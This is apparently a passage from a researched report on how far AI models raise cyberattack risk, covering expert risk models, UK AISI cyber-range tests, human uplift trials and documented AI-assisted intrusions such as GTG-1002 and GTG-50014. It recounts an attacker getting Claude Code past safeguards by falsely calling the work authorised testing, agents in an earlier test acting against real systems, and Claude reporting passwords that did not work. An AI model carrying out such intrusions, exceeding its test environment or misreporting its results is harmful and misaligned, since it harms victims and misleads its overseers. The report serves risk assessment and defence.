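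The team then checked whether the result was believable. It implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs. Across all the groups that lease ransomware, that would be about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted for 2024. This roughly supports the ransom figures but does little to support the recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the harm and come mostly from a survey by one security company.

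### Adding AI to the model

No one can watch the same thousand gangs work with and without AI, so the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as a stand-in for what AI can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws whose finders earned rewards.

Experts then estimated how often each stage of the attack would work if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one. They made similar estimates for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the harm. These estimates link test scores to risk, so an analyst can use a new model's scores to estimate its risk without questioning the experts again.

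Some of the benchmarks are only loosely related to what they are used to estimate. For example, the team found no suitable benchmark for persuading people, so the estimated odds of a successful ransom negotiation depend on scores for hacking puzzles. Several of the experts objected that an AI can excel at technical work without being any better at negotiating.

For the scenario with smaller firms, the team invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each separately gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for 50 combinations of factor and task. The nine then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. This procedure is called a Delphi study.

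Repeating that for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

To pool the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, so one person's high guess for the number of gangs is never multiplied by another's low guess for the damage.

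The model distinguishes two levels of AI. "State of the art" means the best scores the team could find in October 2025, when the leading model solved about half of Cybench. "Saturated" means an AI that can solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' most likely values were:

| Stage | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated AI |
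|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The other four stages started at 85 or 90 percent and had little room to improve. Multiplying the most likely values for each stage gives a rough estimate of an attempt's chance of success, though the team warns against relying on it. By this estimate, the chance rises from 6.4 percent to about 10 percent with the AI of October 2025. With saturated AI it doubles to about 13 percent, although no stage gains more than 17 percentage points.

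(One oddity in the table is that the better AI helps slightly less with Execution. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which makes no sense when the question tells them that the AI can also do all the easier ones.)

### What the estimates showed

| Attack | Level | Victim | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Higher, with the largest rise |
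| Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Higher |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Higher |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Higher |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Firms with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue | Lower |
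| Power cut | OC4 | Regional electricity company | Higher |
| Power cut | OC4 | Electricity company serving several states | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large defence contractor | Lower |

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose further with saturated AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably. The falls in the other two scenarios are also doubtful. The team thinks two effects contributed to them. The simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools might slow down or mislead very skilled hackers, and they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and pulled the average down.

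The main cause of the increase varied between scenarios. In some, AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly raised the odds of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was the only factor that never contributed the most, partly because the simulated experts expected gangs that attacked more often to attract the police. AI helped attackers most at the Execution, Initial Access and Impact stages overall, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

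The team also found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them. That doesn't settle whether AI mainly helps amateurs, because the scenarios at different skill levels also differ in their victims and methods. The paired scenarios for ransomware and power cuts keep the attacker the same and change only the size of the victim. They test target uplift, the kind most directly relevant to catastrophe, and the results were mixed. In the ransomware pair, AI drew more gangs towards small firms but hardly any more towards large ones. In the power cut pair, AI increased the number of attackers proportionally more for large companies than for small ones, but successful attacks on large companies grew less.

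In the scenario closest to a catastrophe, state hackers attack a large power company, cutting off about 1 million customers and causing billions of dollars in direct losses. The simulated experts thought that the AI of October 2025 could not meaningfully help with the sophisticated exploits this would need, but that an AI able to solve the hardest test tasks probably could. If they are right, the risk may stay nearly flat for a while and then jump when AI removes a bottleneck, as in the invented example.

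### How far to trust the figures

These estimates are very uncertain. In the scenario with smaller firms and the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure was about $103 million a year, but 5 percent of the simulated values were below $9 million and 5 percent were above $1.7 billion. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it reflects only the opinions of an AI.

The team could compare the simulated experts with human ones on that one scenario. The two groups' probability estimates were close, within 6 percent on average. For quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compounded, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large. The human experts also allowed for more extreme outcomes as AI improved, while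 the simulated experts did not. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the model understates the risk in all of them.

The nine human experts were not necessarily right either. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. They also disagreed about facts that no benchmark can settle. Some thought that a newcomer's main obstacle is getting an established ransomware group to accept them (LockBit, once the largest, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin), and AI does not help with that. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak policing.

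Two other simplifications make the risk look higher. The model assumes that attackers can use an AI's full abilities, as if no developer's safeguards worked, and it leaves out defenders' reactions, including their own use of AI. However, the AI scores are out of date, which makes the risk look lower. A year after the team collected them, GPT-6 Cyber was writing hundreds of working exploits, so the "saturated" results are probably a better guide to late 2026 than the "state of the art" ones.

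Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in comparisons and in giving critics something specific to dispute. A reader who thinks AI will bring in 100 new ransomware gangs rather than ten can replace that one number and see how the results change.

The model's main limitation for assessing catastrophic risk is its choice of scenarios. None of the nine involves malware that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, or a break-in at one supplier that stops thousands of customers from working, as in the Change Healthcare attack. Both attacks caused more than a billion dollars in damage. The team favoured common attacks, for which some data exists, but the worst disasters are rare. The model also counts all harm in dollars, so it cannot show whether an attack would kill 5 people or 500.

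### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Another way to get numbers is to ask a large group directly about the worst outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on one such survey, the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier for its million-death threshold. It was also a Delphi study, in which experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. From the second round on, they saw the group's earlier answers and comments and could revise their own.

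Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps against AI risks. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 84 of the 272 claimed expertise in the category that includes hacking.

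On average, those experts gave a 21 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes, and 12 percent with pragmatic steps. If the risk were the same every year, 21 percent over five years would be about 4.6 percent a year. Experts also named this category among their top three concerns more often than any other.

However, the 21 percent also covers biological and chemical weapons, autonomous weapons and other uses of AI to cause mass harm, and the survey did not ask about cyberattacks separately. If it had, the panel's estimate for them should have been no higher than 21 percent, and it could have been far lower if most of the experts were thinking of engineered diseases.

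The meaning of "catastrophic" also varied. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a power failure across several countries or the worldwide collapse of democracy would all qualify. The survey did not say that the harm had to come from one incident, which matters for hacking because ordinary cybercrime may already cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. One expert argued that cyberattacks were already past the catastrophic level. The same expert wrote that attacks involving AI alone cost far more than $20 billion a year, mistaking that figure for the threshold of $100 billion. An expert who adds up a year's crime will put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic", while one who imagines a single enormous attack may put only two or three there.

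Saeri and colleagues report a margin of 15.1 to 27.5 percent around the panel's average, which reflects only how precisely they measured that average. The experts' opinions varied much more. They mostly agreed that AI risks would do substantial harm but disagreed sharply about how likely the extreme outcomes were, particularly where there are no comparable cases in history.

The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than others, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. The panel also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic steps in place. The survey format may have raised some of these estimates, since an expert who has to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each.

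Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's answers are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is a weak check, because an estimate of about 2 percent would be within a factor of ten of 21 percent.

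### From average losses to the chance of a catastrophe

The SaferAI model estimates the average yearly cost of fairly common attacks, while the survey covered harm on the scale of a world crisis. A single attack that kills 60 people or costs $2 billion falls between the two. On the survey's scale, 60 deaths count as "substantial," two levels below "catastrophic," and $2 billion counts as "severe," one level below. The panel's 21 percent is therefore of little use for estimating the chance of an attack that reaches the thresholds in American state law.

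Average costs can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one kind of attack happens 1,000 times a year and costs $1 million each time, while another happens once a century and costs $100 billion. Both have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, so a model of expected harm ranks them as equal, though only the rare one could be a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They asked experts for typical values and plausible ranges, but people find it hard to judge intuitively how likely or how large extreme losses are. They suggest estimating the extremes separately and reporting the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

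That would also require the share of successful attacks that cause harm above the threshold. Again with invented figures, if 100 attacks succeed each year and one success in 10,000 costs more than a billion dollars, the chance of such an attack is about 1 percent a year. If AI doubled both the number of successes and the share that cost this much, the chance would rise to about 4 percent.

Analysts know very little about that share, since only a few attacks have caused more than a billion dollars in damage. It also depends less on hacking skill than the other factors do. The nine human experts disagreed on a smaller version of the question, whether AI would raise ransoms. Some said it would hardly raise them, because criminals already ask for about as much as a victim can afford. Others expected "nastier" ransomware that threatens hospital patients, which could push the upper limit much higher.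 For larger disasters, the share depends mostly on how many organisations rely on the same supplier or software and how quickly they can recover, and no AI benchmark measures either.

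## Experiments on what AI adds to an attacker

The risk models depend on experts' guesses about how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Experiments can replace some of those guesses with measurements. Most published experiments test a model working alone on practice targets, and only a few compare people working with and without a model's help. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

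### How long a task a model can finish

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". They range from challenges for technically minded people with little security experience to expert-level ones for specialists with ten years or more. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

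*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI converts these results into task lengths to track progress over time. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes with an 80 percent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it could usually do a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself took.

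In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, has published results that imply a similar pace for ordinary software tasks, with the horizon doubling every 4.2 months.

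Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends, and AISI ran out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In May 2026, it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

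### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising a whole attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them. "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from scouting to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, and attacking it takes seven steps.

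For each run, AISI puts the model inside the network, gives it a goal and lets it work without human help until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. Only a complete attack counts as a solve, but AISI also records how far each failed run got. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32 in a single run.

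| Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
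| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, according to IAPS, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate office, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps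 helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, helped to review the design.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models started without login details, on a separate machine that could reach the network, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research network. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

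GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours. At the median price, one attempt on each of 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000, less than one percent of the ransom UnitedHealth paid after the Change Healthcare attack. That estimate covers only the computing and assumes the attacker has a model without working safeguards.

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. It also kept the models off the internet, having tightened its controls after agents in an earlier test acted against real systems, an incident it discusses in *Building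 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Results on real software are more mixed. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current products with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. However, it solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

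AISI has also tried models on a real cloud system. For less than £150, one of them found a five-step route that an ordinary user could take to access other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### What the test networks leave out

Nobody defended any of these ranges. Zero Energy had automatic security software, but no person or AI was watching for alarms. In the earlier ranges, actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company had no consequences for the model.

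Small risks of detection add up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, the attacker gets through unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time, even when every step works.

Current models seem to be better at breaking in than at hiding. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's short tasks in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but succeeded at evasion only 52 percent of the time, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on several ranges, found that they varied a lot from run to run, struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in and left warning signals when the range had defences. In March 2026 the NCSC also thought that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

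A noisy attack is easier to catch only if the organisation is monitoring its systems at the time. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run could start at midnight and finish before the morning shift arrives.

The ranges are also small and tidy. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, while NotPetya wiped 49,000 at Maersk alone. Zero Energy has no real users, cloud services or forgotten old equipment. A larger network is harder for an agent to keep track of, but careless users and neglected machines give it more ways in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh does not think the result proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he considers it possible, and perhaps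 likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Most runs began with some access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. This difference is probably minor, because breaking in was rarely the hard part of past attacks.

Physical equipment is a bigger gap in the evidence. A model that solves Cooling Tower can work through a simulated control system, but real pumps and turbines have wear, faults and safety devices that a simulation may leave out. Triton failed in a real plant even though its makers had built it for the right controller. Researchers do not seem to have published a test of an AI model on a working industrial plant, so the experiments offer little evidence about the attacks most likely to kill people.

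In other ways the tests understate what an attacker could do. AISI used simple scaffolding, fixed budgets, and no human help. A skilled hacker who helps the agent when it gets stuck might do better than either could alone.

### Trials with people

Very few studies have measured how much better people do at hacking with a model's help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the main one, a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. The participants tried three attack chains, with tasks in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

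Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast.

These differences were mostly not statistically significant, and the groups were small. If the trial had four equal groups of about 39 people, and about half of each finished, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more in roughly one trial in nine. The trial therefore found no clear uplift, but could easily have missed a fairly large one.

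AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals because of its safeguards, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

The models in that trial were chatbots, which leave the person to carry out each step. By April 2026, RAND had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which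 saved time and money. If an organisation doesn't fully clean up after a break-in, the next one could therefore be faster and cheaper.

RAND did not watch novices install and direct the agent, so this experiment was not a second trial with people. It still makes the first trial's weak result a poor guide to late 2026, because on practice systems with no defenders, someone who can run an agent no longer needs most of the skills that the 2025 participants lacked. Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already.

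Researchers disagree about whether AI helps beginners or experts more. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams did worse. The pattern in RAND's trial was the opposite. However, Hack The Box did not assign teams to use AI at random, so the elite teams with AI may have been stronger to begin with.

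EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) studied people working out what a finished program does without its source code, and found that novices with AI understood programs as well as experts did. The AI was worst at spotting flaws, because its false alarms wasted people's time and made them trust it less. An AI could help a beginner understand a program and still mislead anyone who cannot tell when it is wrong.

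Other studies that sound like uplift trials measure different things. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested models rather than beginners on eight attack tasks that a beginner might try. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 contestants who all had an AI assistant, and compared them with agents on the same puzzles.

No published trial seems to have tested people using current agents against a defended network. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker in Zero Energy. The trials measure whether more attempts succeed, but they provide almost no evidence on the other two kinds of uplift in Murray and colleagues' model, which are whether attackers launch more attacks and whether they take on larger victims. An experiment on the number of attacks would have to give people weeks and many targets,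 and count how many targets they could handle at once.

### The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to only about 50 companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software first. Some critics called the restriction overblown or a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

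The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, and that OpenAI had released it without a catastrophe. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

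Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap slightly, but Mythos Preview was also well ahead on newer, harder tests.

The model's advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching.

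Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms to the maintainers of curl, a code library that many experts and AI tools had already checked. The startup AISLE said even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

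The security company XBOW tested the model independently and found that it missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit building was real, but that the gain in flaw finding was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. That gain still matters a great deal to defenders, because people have to check what the model reports.

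The safe launch of GPT-5.5 says little about the danger. Its public version has safeguards, and criminals need time to change how they work.

Since then, other models have overtaken Mythos. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview completed 29 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 37 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27 percent and GPT-6 Astra 59 percent. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's attack testing for Glasswing, predicted that Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models within a year, and this happened in less than eight months. Anthropic's claims about exploits have held up, but withholding one model gave defenders only a short head start.

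### How far open-weight models lag behind

Once an open-weight model is as good at hacking as a closed one, the closed model's safeguards no longer hold attackers back. Safeguards can therefore delay attackers by at most roughly the time the best open models take to catch up with the best closed ones, and by less if attackers get round them.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June. It matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on the longer ranges. IAPS had predicted in April that Chinese models might reach the level of Opus 4.6 by September, so they reached it about three months early on short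 tasks.

The open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Built-in refusals barely slowed AISI's testing.

AISI warned that open models might not repeat the sudden jump of April 2026 as quickly, and the next big open release, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, supported that. British and American government testers examined it in July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But a model that trails the leaders badly can still be dangerous to a poorly defended company. *Sovereign by necessity?*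 concluded in August that carrying out a whole intrusion against a poorly defended network was no longer limited to a few closed models.

Haigh estimated in December that the lag was four to six months, which would mean open models match the Astra models during 2027. Developers can still choose to leave some abilities out of the models they release. In October Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking abilities of its newest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

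It is unclear how long such a reduction lasts. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Restoring an ability that the developer has weakened may be harder, but anyone who downloads the model can keep trying. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs about three terabytes of memory. That is far more than a home computer has, but a gang could rent servers with enough.

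## Documented AI-assisted attacks, step by step

The test networks in these experiments had no human defenders and no real victims. Since August 2025, AI companies and security firms have also published detailed accounts of people using AI models against live targets. An AI company can read what attackers asked its model to do, but often can't see what happened on the victims' machines. A security firm can examine those machines, or a server that attackers carelessly left open to the internet, but rarely gets the full exchange with the model. Both also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, contains the company's most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

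### The extortion of 17 organisations

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal used Claude Code in the summer of 2025 to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demand money for keeping it private. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that set out preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weak ones, so the victims were largely organisations that happened to be exposed.

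The AI also took part in nearly every later stage. It found the most important servers, collected passwords and disguised a known hacking tool to get it past Windows' security software. It sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote each a separate ransom note. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, usually within two or three days. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of misuse. It did not report how many victims paid.

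Even if all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the billion-dollar threshold. But the same access would have allowed much more damage. Anthropic published a simulated version of the summaries Claude wrote for the criminal after a break-in. It lists options that include destroying the backups and encrypting the whole network, both of which ransomware gangs have done to hospitals.

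### GTG-1002 and the doubts about it

Anthropic labels groups that misuse AI with codes beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group". The best known is GTG-1002, which the company described as Chinese state-sponsored when it announced the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built software that let Claude Code carry out most of the attack, from scouting networks and finding flaws to collecting passwords and sorting stolen data.

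Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Humans stepped in at roughly four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in and to decide which data to take. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days tracing it, closed the attackers' accounts and notified victims and the authorities.

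Many security researchers were sceptical, with some reason. The account came only from Anthropic, which did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that would have let others look for the same attackers in their own records. Anthropic also sells AI for security work, so it has a commercial interest in people believing AI attacks are a serious threat.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to interpret too. An agent can send thousands of requests while a person makes one decision, so the AI can account for nearly all the actions even if the human made every important choice. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude made things up during the campaign, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

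The GTG-1002 campaign may well have happened much as Anthropic described it, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the details. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated now worked in a similar way. It published server addresses and other traces for several of these newer cases, which makes them easier to check.

### GTG-50014, from stolen keys to 200 customers

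ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. Anthropic suspects that several separate groups of ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude, and tracks them together as GTG-50014. The groups used their own tools but followed the same general pattern, so the stages below come from several break-ins.

The attackers began by collecting passwords and access keys (Reconnaissance and Resource Development), which companies sometimes leave inside the apps they publish. One French-speaking operator used ten cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search them for these secrets. The system tested each key it found and sent the working ones to a chat group. A second system gathered stolen keys for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of the operator's confirmed break-ins used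 keys from these two systems.

Collecting on this scale works even when useful keys are rare. If only one app in 10,000 contained a useful key, 1.8 million apps would still yield 180 keys. A person searching by hand would have to guess which apps were worth the time.

With a working key, the attackers could log in (Initial Access). Some affiliates also phoned or emailed employees to trick them into giving access. A human operator then set a general goal, such as retrieving customer data, and left the AI to examine the systems, write and run scripts, summarise the results and continue until it finished. Anthropic notes that the operator often did not understand the victim's systems and relied on the AI for the details.

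Attackers usually used one stolen key to get others (Credential Access, Discovery and Privilege Escalation). In one case, the attackers used a single developer's stolen access token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A service issues an access token after someone logs in, and whoever holds it can act as that user without the password. The attackers also created their own keys so they could return after the victim replaced the stolen ones (Persistence).

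The most serious step was moving from a supplier to its customers. One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Each set was a possible way into a customer's own systems. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

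In another supply-chain attack, the intruder exploited a flaw in a software vendor's website and took data from thousands of its customers. Claude helped the attacker understand the vendor's systems, create more powerful access tokens and build tools for copying data in bulk. Anthropic describes the AI as working more as an assistant in this attack, which had the larger number of victims.

The last stages were theft and extortion (Exfiltration and Impact). The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They published the stolen data on a website to pressure the company to pay. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. One attacker claimed to have collected official rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to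 two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the affiliates and contacted victims and government authorities. It gives no total for the ransoms or the victims' costs. A ban stops only the use of Claude, so the attackers could have moved to an open-weight model.

Throughout, people chose what to attack, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic found the same division of work in most of its cases. It also found no simple link between the AI's autonomy and harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

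### Malware that agents rebuild

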